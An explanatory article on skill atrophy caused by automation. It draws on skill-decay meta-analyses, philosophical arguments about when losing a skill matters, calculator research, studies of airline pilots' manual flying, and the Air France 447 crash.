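# Skill atrophy from automation: when losing a capacity is harmless and when it is a warning sign

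## What it means to lose a skill to a machine

Skill atrophy is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Automation is a common cause. When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it practise less, and after months or years they do it worse. Their successors may never learn it. This worry is old, but AI systems that write, diagnose and program have revived it. It is less clear how much these losses matter, since people have already handed many skills to machines and miss few of them.

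A skill is a learned ability to do something well, which is more than knowing facts about it. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) gives the example of a novice cook who may have memorised every step of a difficult recipe but still be unable to cook it precisely under time pressure. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, John Danaher defines automation as machines performing tasks that humans or animals once performed. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI system, to do part of a mental task. Automation and offloading overlap, but a shopping list offloads memory without automating anything, and a power loom automates work that was mostly manual.

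Offloading makes a task easier, but it also changes which abilities the task exercises. In Danaher's example, someone who does a sum on paper no longer has to picture the numbers, but does have to set them out in a form that makes the sum easy.

### Four meanings of deskilling

Deskilling is the wider term for loss of skill when technology takes over work. Writers use it to mean at least four different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

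In its narrowest sense, deskilling means skill atrophy, where a person gets worse at a skill. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a review of the medical literature by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, uses the word this way and lists skill erosion, skill decay and skill fade as synonyms. The natural way to look for evidence of it is to compare the same people before and after the machine was introduced.

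A learner who lets the machine do the exercises may never acquire the skill. Medical educators call this never-skilling, and Natali and colleagues call it upskilling inhibition. A before-and-after test cannot detect it, because the learner never had the skill to lose, so researchers have to compare the learner with people who trained without the machine. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, distinguish a related failure, mis-skilling, in which a trainee picks up a flawed ability that looks like real learning.

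Researchers who study work often use "deskilling" to mean a change in the job, which can happen without any worker losing skill. The classic source is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which describes how work is broken into standardised tasks that require less expertise. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, count it as deskilling when an AI system brings novices closer to the level of experts, because workers then need less skill to perform well. They cite a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent overall and by 34 percent among novice and less skilled agents, with hardly any gain for experienced ones. In another of their examples, 50 non-programmers used a language model to replicate a web page, and 95 percent of them finished in about the same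 time as professionals. Both results show less skilled people performing better with AI, and neither shows that anyone lost skill.

An organisation or society can also lose a skill, once nobody in it can do the task. Crowston and Bolici describe a company whose accountants relied on a highly automated software package until neither they nor the company could carry out a particular accounting process without it. When the company switched to a less automated package, disruption followed. A society can keep a skill that most people have forgotten if a few specialists still practise it. It can also lose a skill without any atrophy, if the last practitioners retire with their ability intact but have trained no one.

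### How unused skills fade

The standard reference on forgetting through disuse is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), a meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues. They statistically pooled earlier experiments that trained people in a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. For each experiment they computed an effect size, *d*, which is the average score after the gap minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If trainees average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *d* of −1 means the average has dropped to 60. After removing 11 outliers, they found an average *d* of −0.95 across the remaining 178 results. By convention, an effect of 0.8 in either direction counts as large.

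Tatel later reran the analysis on studies from the same period, keeping only skills with a hands-on, physical component. The two sets of figures look like this, with the number of results behind each in brackets:

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy in physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89), from day 1 | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
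| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Longer gaps go with greater loss, but the loss doesn't increase steadily in either column. The rows come from different experiments on different tasks, and some are based on only a few results. The figure usually quoted from Arthur and colleagues, −1.4 after more than a year, comes from their abstract, but their results table gives −1.27, based on three data points. They also write that the average participant was by then performing at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild. If scores follow a normal distribution, a *d* of −1.4 means the average person scored below about 92 percent of the newly trained group.

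Among the rows based on many results, the columns differ most in the first week. Tatel suggests this is because the older set included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may well forget faster than manual skills.

With the newer studies added, Tatel could treat time as continuous. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month of little or no use, and speed by 0.06. On that trend, someone who finished training at the 90th percentile for accuracy would fall to about the 61st percentile of the original group after nine to twelve months. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of this work, draws on 457 reports and expresses the decline as a share of what training had added. Half the gain in accuracy is gone after about 6.5 months, and half the gain in speed after about 13.

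Individual skills vary widely around these averages. In the dissertation, the length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the real variation among accuracy results. A separate meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear relation with time.

Some of the variation depends on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found more decay in cognitive tasks (−1.15) than in physical ones (−0.75), and much more in tasks scored for accuracy (−1.00) than for speed (−0.32). They excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, and such rehearsal might have helped preserve cognitive skills. Tatel found that accuracy declined less on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and that performance tended to decline less on complex tasks than on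 simple ones. These may be the same finding, since the laboratory tasks were also the simpler ones. The evidence conflicts on fixed sequences such as a preflight check. Older reviews held that these skills fade faster than continuous ones such as tracking a target, Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, and Tatel found no consistent difference.

I think most readers of the literature would say these numbers apply only loosely to a doctor or pilot whose work a machine has partly taken over.

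Laboratory studies supplied 88 percent of the results that Arthur and colleagues pooled, and the typical participant had only just learned the task before stopping entirely. Experienced professionals have practised far beyond first mastery, which psychologists call overlearning. Earlier reviews ranked overlearning as the strongest protection against forgetting, though Arthur and colleagues had too little data to test this properly. Automation also seldom eliminates practice, and Tatel found that even occasional practice slowed the loss of accuracy. The decay figures are a better guide to manual skills that operators learn once and then hardly ever use. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of the retention research, describes this problem as prevalent in automated systems.

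### Why relearning is quicker

A person who has lost a skill usually regains it in less time than it took to learn. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in 1885, using lists of nonsense syllables. His measure, savings, is the share of the original learning time that the learner saves the second time round. In the notation of *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*:

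*Q(t) = (L − Lₜ) / L*

Here *L* is the time first spent learning and *Lₜ* is the time spent relearning after a gap of length *t*. If a list took 20 minutes to learn and takes 10 to relearn, savings are 0.5. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* repeated the experiment closely and obtained a very similar curve, except that savings were lower at 31 days. Physical skills behave in much the same way. Tatel points out that the saying that a skill comes back "like riding a bicycle" describes relearning, since the returning rider wobbles at first but soon rides smoothly.

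A surviving trace of the skill, too weak to use but strong enough to build on, cannot fully explain why relearning is faster than first learning. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* separated people's adaptation to a movement task into a part that persists over time and a part that fades quickly. Relearning was faster in the part that fades quickly, but in the persistent part it was if anything slower than first learning.

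Quick relearning is little help to someone who has to perform at once. In Tatel's example of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the quality of the first compressions may decide whether the patient survives. A person who never had the skill can't rely on quick relearning and needs the full original learning time, as well as someone who can still teach it. Skill atrophy is therefore easier to repair than never-skilling, even when the two produce the same test score.

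### Performance alone and performance with the machine

A person's unaided performance, or how well they do a task with the machine switched off, can fall while the work itself improves. Danaher, following the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, separates the personal level (what the individual does) from the system level (what the individual and the tool achieve together).

Suppose a proofreader catches 80 of every 100 errors working alone and 90 with a checking program. Three years later, the program has improved but she is out of practice, so she catches 96 with it and only 70 alone. A publisher that tests only the finished proofs won't notice that her own skill has declined. But when the program is down, the publisher will get worse proofs than it did before buying the program.

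*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people working with AI are often more capable than people working alone. The field evidence that using AI leaves people less capable when they work without it is thin: a single contested study of colonoscopy, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

### An old worry

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the god Theuth presented his inventions, including writing, to Thamus, king of Egypt. Thamus objected that writing would "produce forgetfulness in the minds of those who learn to use it" (in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation) because they would stop practising their memory, which is a complaint about atrophy. He added that pupils would read a great deal without instruction and seem wise without being so, which is closer to never-skilling.

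Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* traces modern concern about deskilling to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century. Braverman's book came out in 1974, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge included the decay of operators' manual skills among her "ironies of automation". The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had dissented in 1911, arguing that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them.

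Thamus had a point about memory, though people who find the worry overblown often cite him because writing turned out so well. *Cut the Bullshit*, an essay on generative AI in universities, concedes that people trained in oral cultures have powers of recall that seem almost superhuman to literate people. Literate societies lost much of that ability but gained archives. In the terms of the proofreader example, unaided memory declined while the joint performance of people and texts improved enormously.

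Danaher gives two reasons why this success does not settle later cases. First, writing and AI assistants are both tools for thinking, but they differ in their uses and consequences, so a specific complaint about AI deserves its own answer. A text stores what somebody has already thought, for instance, whereas an AI assistant can also work out the answer. Second, Thamus looks foolish only in hindsight. Readers today know what came of writing, but neither AI's critics nor their opponents know yet what will come of AI.

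## The argument that losing a skill matters only if it is still needed

Whitehead gave the best-known defence of letting skills go. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), he attacked the copybook advice to cultivate the habit of thinking about what we are doing, on the grounds that thought is scarce. "Operations of thought are like cavalry charges in a battle," he wrote in a passage that Danaher quotes, because an army can make only a few, they need fresh horses, and they should be saved for the decisive moments.

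Whitehead's praise of operations that people can perform without thinking applies both to practised skills and to tasks handed to machines, but only the latter raise a question about lost skill. A practised pianist plays scales without thinking and can still play them. Someone who adds with a calculator also gets the sum without thinking, but may become less able to add because the machine now does it.

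Danaher turns Whitehead's claim into a defence of AI assistants, in five steps:

1. Mental labour is hard and finite, so time spent on trivial matters leaves less for important ones.
2. It is good for people to have the time and ability to think about important things.
3. So it would be good to spend less mental labour on trivial matters and more on important ones.
4. AI assistants reduce the mental labour that trivial matters take.
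5. So it would be good to hand more mental operations to AI assistants.

Danaher does not intend this as a formally valid argument, and it has a gap. Step 3 is that people should think less about trivial matters and more about important ones, but step 4 supports only the first half. People may spend the effort they save on important matters or on other trivial ones. The technology writer Nicholas Carr goes further and argues that relying on machines weakens the very ability to think important thoughts. In favor of assistants, Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggesting that people short of money, food or time have less attention left for anything else. An assistant that took over some of their mental load might help them more than it helps people without those shortages.

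### Danaher's bank account

Danaher himself defends a more modest position. He argues that getting worse at a task because a machine does it is not in itself a problem, since the task may not matter much and people may be better off without it. His example is his own household budget. He was no good at tracking his spending, found it mind-numbingly boring, and had tried and failed several times. Then his bank began sorting his transactions into categories, charting them and suggesting ways to save. He no longer tries to keep a running total in his head, and he has no doubt that this causes some decline in his ability. But he is more aware of his spending than before, and he saves more each month.

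The example is convincing partly because so little is at stake. Danaher had hardly any budgeting skill to lose. As he points out, nobody pays him to budget or relies on his advice, and he can judge the software by how much he saves. His paper also covers only personal uses of AI, not commercial or public ones. Extending his claim to surgeons or air traffic controllers requires further premises, because other people depend on their skill.

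Danaher acknowledges that someone who relies on a network of devices is in trouble if it breaks down. Whether to keep up a skill as insurance depends on how likely a breakdown is and how much damage it would do. He thinks total disconnection is rare enough that the effort may be wasted. He would avoid AI assistance where the task is valuable in itself, the decline in skill is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight.

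### The five conditions

The argument from need makes these qualifications into premises and adds what is required when other people depend on the work. In its strongest form, it holds that people can safely let a skill go if:

1. the machine stays available, or enough people can take over when it fails;
2. the machine does the task at least as well as people did, and someone catches its errors;
3. losing the skill does not damage other skills that people still need, or stop them from learning those skills;
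4. people valued the skill only for its results;
5. if any of the first four assumptions proved wrong, someone would notice and could undo the mistake in time.

Suppose hospital pharmacists used to work out children's doses by hand and now leave it to a program, and all five conditions hold. The children get the right doses even when the program is down. The pharmacists are no worse at the rest of their work and do not miss the arithmetic, and regular checks would expose a problem in time to retrain them. Anyone who still objects to the loss has to explain what harm it does, and it is hard to see what that harm could be.

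If one condition fails, the other four can't make up for it. The program may go down on a night when nobody on duty can do the calculation. It may read a weight in pounds as kilograms, and an out-of-practice pharmacist may not notice that the dose is more than double what it should be. Working out doses by hand may have taught pharmacists what a plausible prescription looks like, which they need to know to catch a doctor's mistake. Some may also have taken pride in the calculation, and they lose that even if no patient is harmed.

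The condition about noticing mistakes is needed because a hospital can't be certain that the other four hold. If they do hold, losing the skill is harmless whether or not anyone is watching. But a program that is reliable this year may become less so after the supplier changes it, and a hospital that never tests its pharmacists without the program may discover the problem only after the last pharmacist who could do the calculation has retired. On this argument, then, people can *safely* let a skill go only if they would find out about a mistake in time.

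People often assume that a skill is valuable only for its results. SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) describes a recent paper by the philosopher Sasha Mudd, who calls this habit of judging mental activity purely by its products the output standard. By that standard, a student's essay is worth no more than an equally good one from a machine. The standard seems right for calculating a hospital dose, where the patient cares only that the dose is correct. It is much less obviously right for capacities such as judgement and imagination. In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) calls their loss "constitutive" because he thinks they make us who we are.

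People may be right to keep the machine even when a condition of the argument from need fails. Danaher's rule for avoiding AI assistance weighs the loss of skill against the tool's benefits, and it applies only when three things are all true. The argument from need makes the stronger claim that there is no loss to weigh, so one failed condition defeats it. A program that prevents many dosing errors may be worth having even if nobody can take over from it on some nights. But the hospital then has a real loss to deal with, perhaps by keeping a few pharmacists in practice.

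### When a loss is a warning sign

Losing a skill is a warning sign if it shows that one of the five conditions has failed, or that nobody can tell whether it has. Whether the loss itself does harm is a separate question.

Imagine an accounting firm whose staff are supposed to recalculate a sample of the software's tax figures by hand every week. A new manager discovers that none of them can do it any more. The software has made no mistakes so far, so no client has suffered. But weekly checks would have kept the staff in practice, so their loss of skill is good evidence that the checks stopped some time ago. When the software does make a mistake, nobody is likely to catch it.

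In other cases the loss itself is the harm. Someone who gives up the piano because recordings sound better, and then misses playing, is worse off even if giving it up causes no other harm.

A fall in unaided performance doesn't settle whether the loss is harmful or whether people can still catch the machine's mistakes. Appiah discusses the colonoscopy study, in which doctors' unaided detection of polyps fell by six percentage points after they had been working with AI. He contrasts it with a study of pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised overall detection rates by roughly 20 percent. If the collaboration is saving lives, he argues, doctors would be irresponsible to insist on working alone. This answers the question of harm well, at least while the AI is running. But it doesn't show whether the doctors can still spot what the AI misses, and the fall in their unaided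 detection is a reason to find out.

### The losses Appiah counts as benign

Appiah thinks that most deskilling is benign in the long view, and he describes several ways in which it can be.

Some crafts disappear along with their equipment. Telegraphers had to be fluent in Morse code, linotype operators worked a keyboard that cast type from molten metal, and film editors cut and joined celluloid with splicing tape. Once the telegraph lines, hot-metal presses and film reels were gone, these skills had no use. The argument from need is safest for crafts like these, because no machine has to keep doing the old task well. It is less safe for skills that AI systems take over, such as diagnosing illness or writing programs, because people still need the diagnoses and the programs.

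Other losses are a relief. Few people miss scrubbing laundry by hand or doing long division on paper. Appiah knows a neuroscientist who uses language models to draft the boilerplate in grant proposals, though he is still responsible for the content. He doesn't mind if his grant-writing gets worse, because he sees it as a performance required for funding and not as science. He is probably right to be unconcerned, unless writing proposals used to show him weaknesses in his experiments. In that case he would lose some practice at spotting them, which he still needs to do.

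Deskilling can also open an occupation to more people. Scientists who struggle with English can use a chatbot to draft the statements that ethics boards require, and their English has little to do with the quality of their research. Appiah's main example is a Boston bakery that the sociologist Richard Sennett described. In the 1970s its workers were Greek men who judged by eye and nose when the bread was ready. The ovens burned their arms, and the dough beaters and heavy trays strained their muscles and backs. By the 1990s a mixed group of men and women ran the ovens from a touch screen.

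Appiah acknowledges that although the bread was still good, the new workers knew they were not really bakers. One of them told Sennett, half-joking, "Baking, shoemaking, printing—you name it, I've got the skills," by which she meant that the job required none. Appiah sums up the change as "a wider gate, a lower wage", meaning that more people could do the job but their labour was cheaper.

Finally, people may learn new skills in place of the old ones. Once spreadsheets added up the columns of figures, accountants spent more time on tax strategy and risk. Naturalists who used microscopes needed a new skill of seeing and interpreting. In the 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied pulp mills in the southern United States as they moved from manual to computer control. Operators who had judged the pulp by touch now sat in air-conditioned rooms watching numbers on screens. Some used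 the time to anticipate problems, and one said that "just thinking" had become part of his job. Another compared the work to riding a powerful horse while someone sitting behind him held the reins. The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but Appiah judged that it drained the work of its meaning.

The bakery and the mill both make it harder to assume that people valued the skill only for its results. Customers may have cared only about the bread, but the bakers cared about baking it. The mill also shows why new skills don't prove that nobody needs the old ones. Zuboff's operators had handled pulp before they watched it on a screen, which may have helped them interpret the numbers. Workers who joined later would not have had that experience. We would need to know how well they dealt with problems to tell whether that mattered.

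### The test case of pocket calculators

People often cite the loss of pencil-and-paper arithmetic to pocket calculators as harmless, and some have argued that schools should therefore stop teaching the skill. Tony Ralston, an emeritus professor of computer science and mathematics, called for American elementary schools to do so. He predicted that the hand-wringing over American pupils' poor results in international comparisons would continue until they did.

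Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, compare two meta-analyses of how calculators affect arithmetic in the classroom. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) pooled 54, most of them later. The studies compared pupils who learned mathematics with calculators to pupils who learned it without them. The effect sizes are again in standard deviations, and a positive number means the calculator group did better. The number of studies behind each result is in brackets.

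| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculators in the test | +0.14 (57) | −0.02 (14) |
| Calculation, calculators allowed in the test | +0.64 (29) | +0.32 (19) |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (33) | +0.22 (12) |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 (56) | +0.20 (12) |

Only the first row bears on lost skill. Pupils who had learned with calculators and then had to work without them did about as well as the others, or slightly better. The second row measures what pupils and calculators achieve together, so its larger effects are not surprising.

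The main exception was in the fourth grade, when children are nine or ten. Across seven studies, Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.15 on calculation without a calculator. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average calculator pupil was at about the 44th percentile of the comparison group. They also found a small negative effect for low attainers (−0.11), though it could be due to chance. But Ellington's later dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), found that the paper-and-pencil skills of low-ability students improved in all grades.

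Survey data show a similar pattern by age. Hodgen and colleagues cite an analysis of international tests from 2007 in which nine- and ten-year-olds did worse in countries that allowed free calculator use than in those that restricted or banned it, while pupils about four years older did better with free use than under a ban. Johnny Lott, a former president of the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, reports much the same from American national tests, where frequent calculator use went with lower scores in fourth grade and higher scores in eighth and twelfth. These are only correlations. Countries differ in many other ways, and some teachers may give calculators to young children who are already struggling.

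One explanation is that younger children are still learning the facts that older pupils know by heart. In 2008 the National Mathematics Advisory Panel, a US government panel, warned that calculators would harm fluency to the extent that they kept children from making calculation automatic, according to The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up*. The psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson, drawing on a study she co-wrote, says something similar in *Calculators okay in math class, if students know the facts first* (2008). She says children should first learn to work out answers on their own, and that calculators are then fine even for basic multiplication.

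An English project complicates this explanation. Its pupils used calculators throughout primary school, yet Hodgen and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which they understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it, and used calculators less often than a control group. Their schools had encouraged mental methods from an early age, taught them to break numbers into easier parts, and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. Pupils in the comparison schools practised "quickfire" mental sums and standard written methods, but had little experience of deciding when to use a calculator. So early calculator use need not harm arithmetic if teachers keep teaching children to calculate.

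The same result weakens a distinction that Danaher takes from the scientist David Krakauer. Krakauer calls the abacus a complementary tool, because skilled users can do sums in their heads without it. He calls the calculator a competitive tool, because it replaces the ability and leaves its user no better at arithmetic. The English pupils had calculators for years and became better at doing arithmetic without them. Whether a tool replaces a skill seems to depend on how people use the tool as well as on how it works.

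Pupils in the classroom research mostly kept their arithmetic, so the research doesn't show that people lost the skill to calculators and never missed it. Their schools went on teaching arithmetic, so the studies don't show what would happen if schools stopped, as Ralston wanted. Most of the studies in Ellington's 2003 analysis also tested pupils straight after the teaching, and too few tested them again later to show whether the skill lasted. Studies of schoolchildren also don't cover adults who learned long division and then didn't use it for thirty years. Appiah thinks that calculators did damage mental arithmetic, and he may be right about those adults. MAA (2009), from the Mathematical Association of America, reports that the psychologist Robert Siegler, a member of the advisory panel, said research on the benefits and drawbacks of calculators had basically stopped.

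Even if adults have lost the skill, calculators come closer than most machines to meeting all five conditions. They are cheap and widely available, and they give the right answer if the user presses the right keys. A rough estimate will catch many keying mistakes, and Hodgen and colleagues support teaching pupils to estimate for this reason. Few people treasure long division for its own sake, and a school that still tests children without calculators will notice if their arithmetic gets worse. Legal arguments written by an AI system are much harder to check, so its users can't assume that they could lose their own skill as safely.

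### Who decides that nobody needs a skill

In the Substrate note *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (2026), Doug Belshaw asks whether someone who stops doing long division because they have a calculator has "unlearned" something or been "deskilled". He defines unlearning as deskilling in which a person chooses to lose a skill that no longer has any value to them. He reads Braverman as objecting less to the loss of skill than to managers deciding on it without the workers' consent.

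The argument from need doesn't specify who needs the skill. A bakery owner needs good bread at a low cost, while a baker needs a wage, which is higher when few other people can do the job. Communications of the ACM makes this point about AI, arguing that wages fall if people with little training can do the same work. Even if bread made with the touch screen is just as good and the business no longer needs bakers, the bakers would still be worse off.

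That harm, however, comes mainly from employers no longer paying for the skill, rather than from its atrophy. A baker who kept her skill by practising at home every weekend would face the same pay cut. So the argument from need can be right that forgetting how to bake does no harm, even when the automation that made the skill unnecessary does a great deal. Atrophy does make a baker's position worse in one respect, because if she has forgotten how to bake by hand, she can't leave for a bakery that still does it.

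Neither employers nor workers are neutral judges of whether a skill is still needed. Employers save money if it isn't, and they may see only the finished product. Workers know more about what the skill does from day to day, such as which faults an experienced baker notices early, but they have a reason to exaggerate its importance. Asking them before the machine arrives would at least bring out what they know.

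A worker's consent doesn't settle whether losing a skill matters, either. Belshaw's definition covers only a skill's value to the person who has it, and a doctor might gladly give up a tedious skill that patients still need. Danaher can decide for himself whether to forget how to budget, because he bears nearly all the risk. If a hospital and its doctors agree to let a skill lapse, patients bear much of the risk and may not know about the decision.

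## Skills needed when the machine fails

The first condition of the argument from need is that the machine stays available, or that enough people can take over when it fails. No machine is perfectly reliable, so whether the condition holds often depends on the people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, gives the best-known reason to doubt that they will be ready.

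### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator must then do the tasks the designer couldn't automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a failed machine requires practised control. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Experienced operators are better at judging how much to adjust and when, and Bainbridge says that people lose this judgement in particular if they don't practise. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be a beginner again. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction.

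The operator must also understand the process well enough to work out a response to an unforeseen fault. Bainbridge argues that people acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She mentions a concern that former manual operators were running the automated plants of her day on old skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

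Operators also usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process and controlling it requires unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that the operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has taken away the operator's practice, and an unpractised operator has extra work correcting mistakes.

She also argues that someone who has to take over suddenly lacks a feel for what the process is doing, even if their skills haven't atrophied. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Tests that give people time to prepare may therefore overestimate how well they would cope with a real failure.

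Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She had little data on how much skill operators lost, but researchers have since measured this more closely in airline pilots.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down. They had no autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director (a display that shows pilots how to steer). Cloud hid the runway, so they had to break off the approach and climb away. An examiner judged that 78 percent flew well and 22 percent flew acceptably but weakly. The pilots had all just completed their annual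 licence check, so they were fresh from practice.

Total flying hours did not predict how well a pilot did, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept their speed steadier. The correlation between this practice and variation in speed was −0.44, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Pilots who had spent more of their career in less automated aircraft made smoother control movements in parts of the exercise, but did not keep the aircraft closer to its intended path or speed.

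Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long experience. His tables support this less strongly than they seem to, because he used a more lenient significance test for recent practice than for career experience. The result for speed also passes the stricter test, but a similar result for altitude does not. Better pilots may also choose to fly by hand more often, in which case their skill would explain their practice.

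Comparing long-haul pilots with short-haul pilots partly avoids that problem, because long-haul pilots make few landings even if they want more. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested 27 long-haul captains, who averaged about 3 landings in the past month, and 30 short-haul first officers, who averaged about 17. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the test, so few had volunteered out of confidence. After a simulated autopilot failure, they had to follow the runway's guidance beams by hand. Seven captains and two first officers strayed further than licensing standards allow.

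The captains were also about 20 years older than the first officers. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) analysed 126 pilots, including captains and first officers from both kinds of route, to separate the effect of practice from that of rank. Long-haul pilots again flew less accurately, and the type of route was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The 126 pilots probably include many of the earlier 57, so the two results are not fully independent.

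The long-haul pilots also flew a larger aircraft, the Airbus A340, while the short-haul pilots flew the A320. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge in *Stirring the Pot* that this could have affected the results, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Both aircraft are highly automated, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of making fewer landings than of the effect of automation.

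Pilots may not know how much their skills have declined. Gillen (2010) reports in *Diminishing Skills?* that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, these pilots had rated their skills higher than their performance justified.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied which parts of manual flying suffer most. They asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly a simulator with different systems turned off. A co-pilot working for the researchers followed instructions but gave no advice. Some tasks tested hand-eye skills, while others required pilots to keep track of the flight without the navigation computer or work out which instrument was wrong. The table shows how often pilots made a significant error or failed to identify the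 fault.

| Task | Errors or failures |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the course on arrival, by hand | 1 of 48 |
| Keeping to the altitude on arrival, by hand | 5 of 48 |
| Keeping to the speed on arrival, by hand | 7 of 48 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Locating the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |
| Diagnosing a faulty altimeter | 3 of 16 |
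| Diagnosing a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 |

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Even with the autopilot on, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets and 1 of 48 altitude targets. They did worse under pressure, and in one of the two hand-flying setups they missed 12 of 32 speed targets after breaking off the approach.

The thinking that goes with manual flying was much weaker. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still work the old radio equipment, but they forgot to check the chart, lost track of where they were or didn't prepare for the next step. In another test, the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong. Every pilot noticed a problem, but 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling, or losing lift from its wings. Half resolved the problem within two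 warnings, while the rest got between 4 and 13.

These results fit the finding by Arthur and colleagues that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones. They need not conflict with the loss of precision among long-haul pilots, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 10 knots or 300 feet off, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured smaller deviations. Pilots who rarely practise seem to fly less precisely but can usually still control the aircraft. They are more likely to make mistakes when working out where they are or what has failed.

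None of these researchers tested the same pilots before and after they began using automation, so some of Casner's pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit and two co-pilots were in charge. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

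That display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose for a while, then pulled it up again after the stall warning sounded. The warning continued for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, by which time the aircraft had stalled and was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

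According to the BEA, after the readings failed and the crew made the wrong control inputs, they did not connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for them, did not recognise that they were approaching a stall, and never diagnosed the stall itself. These were failures of diagnosis, like many of those in Casner's simulator.

The crew had plenty of experience. The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, and the co-pilot in the left-hand seat had more than 6,500. But in the previous 30 days, the captain had made three landings and that co-pilot two.

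The BEA placed more emphasis on training that the Air France 447 crew had never had than on skill atrophy, though people often cite the crash as a case of atrophy. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), the co-pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude. FlightGlobal quotes the BEA as saying this lack of training "likely contributed" to the mistakes.

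 The co-pilots could not have lost a skill that they had never learned.

Ordinary work would not have taught the pilots to fly by hand at cruising altitude either. Airbus, which built the aircraft, points out that the autopilot is mandatory in the airspace where airliners usually cruise. If it fails, pilots may have to fly out of that airspace by hand, which they are not allowed to practise in flight. Making more landings would not have been enough, because aircraft behave differently at cruising altitude.

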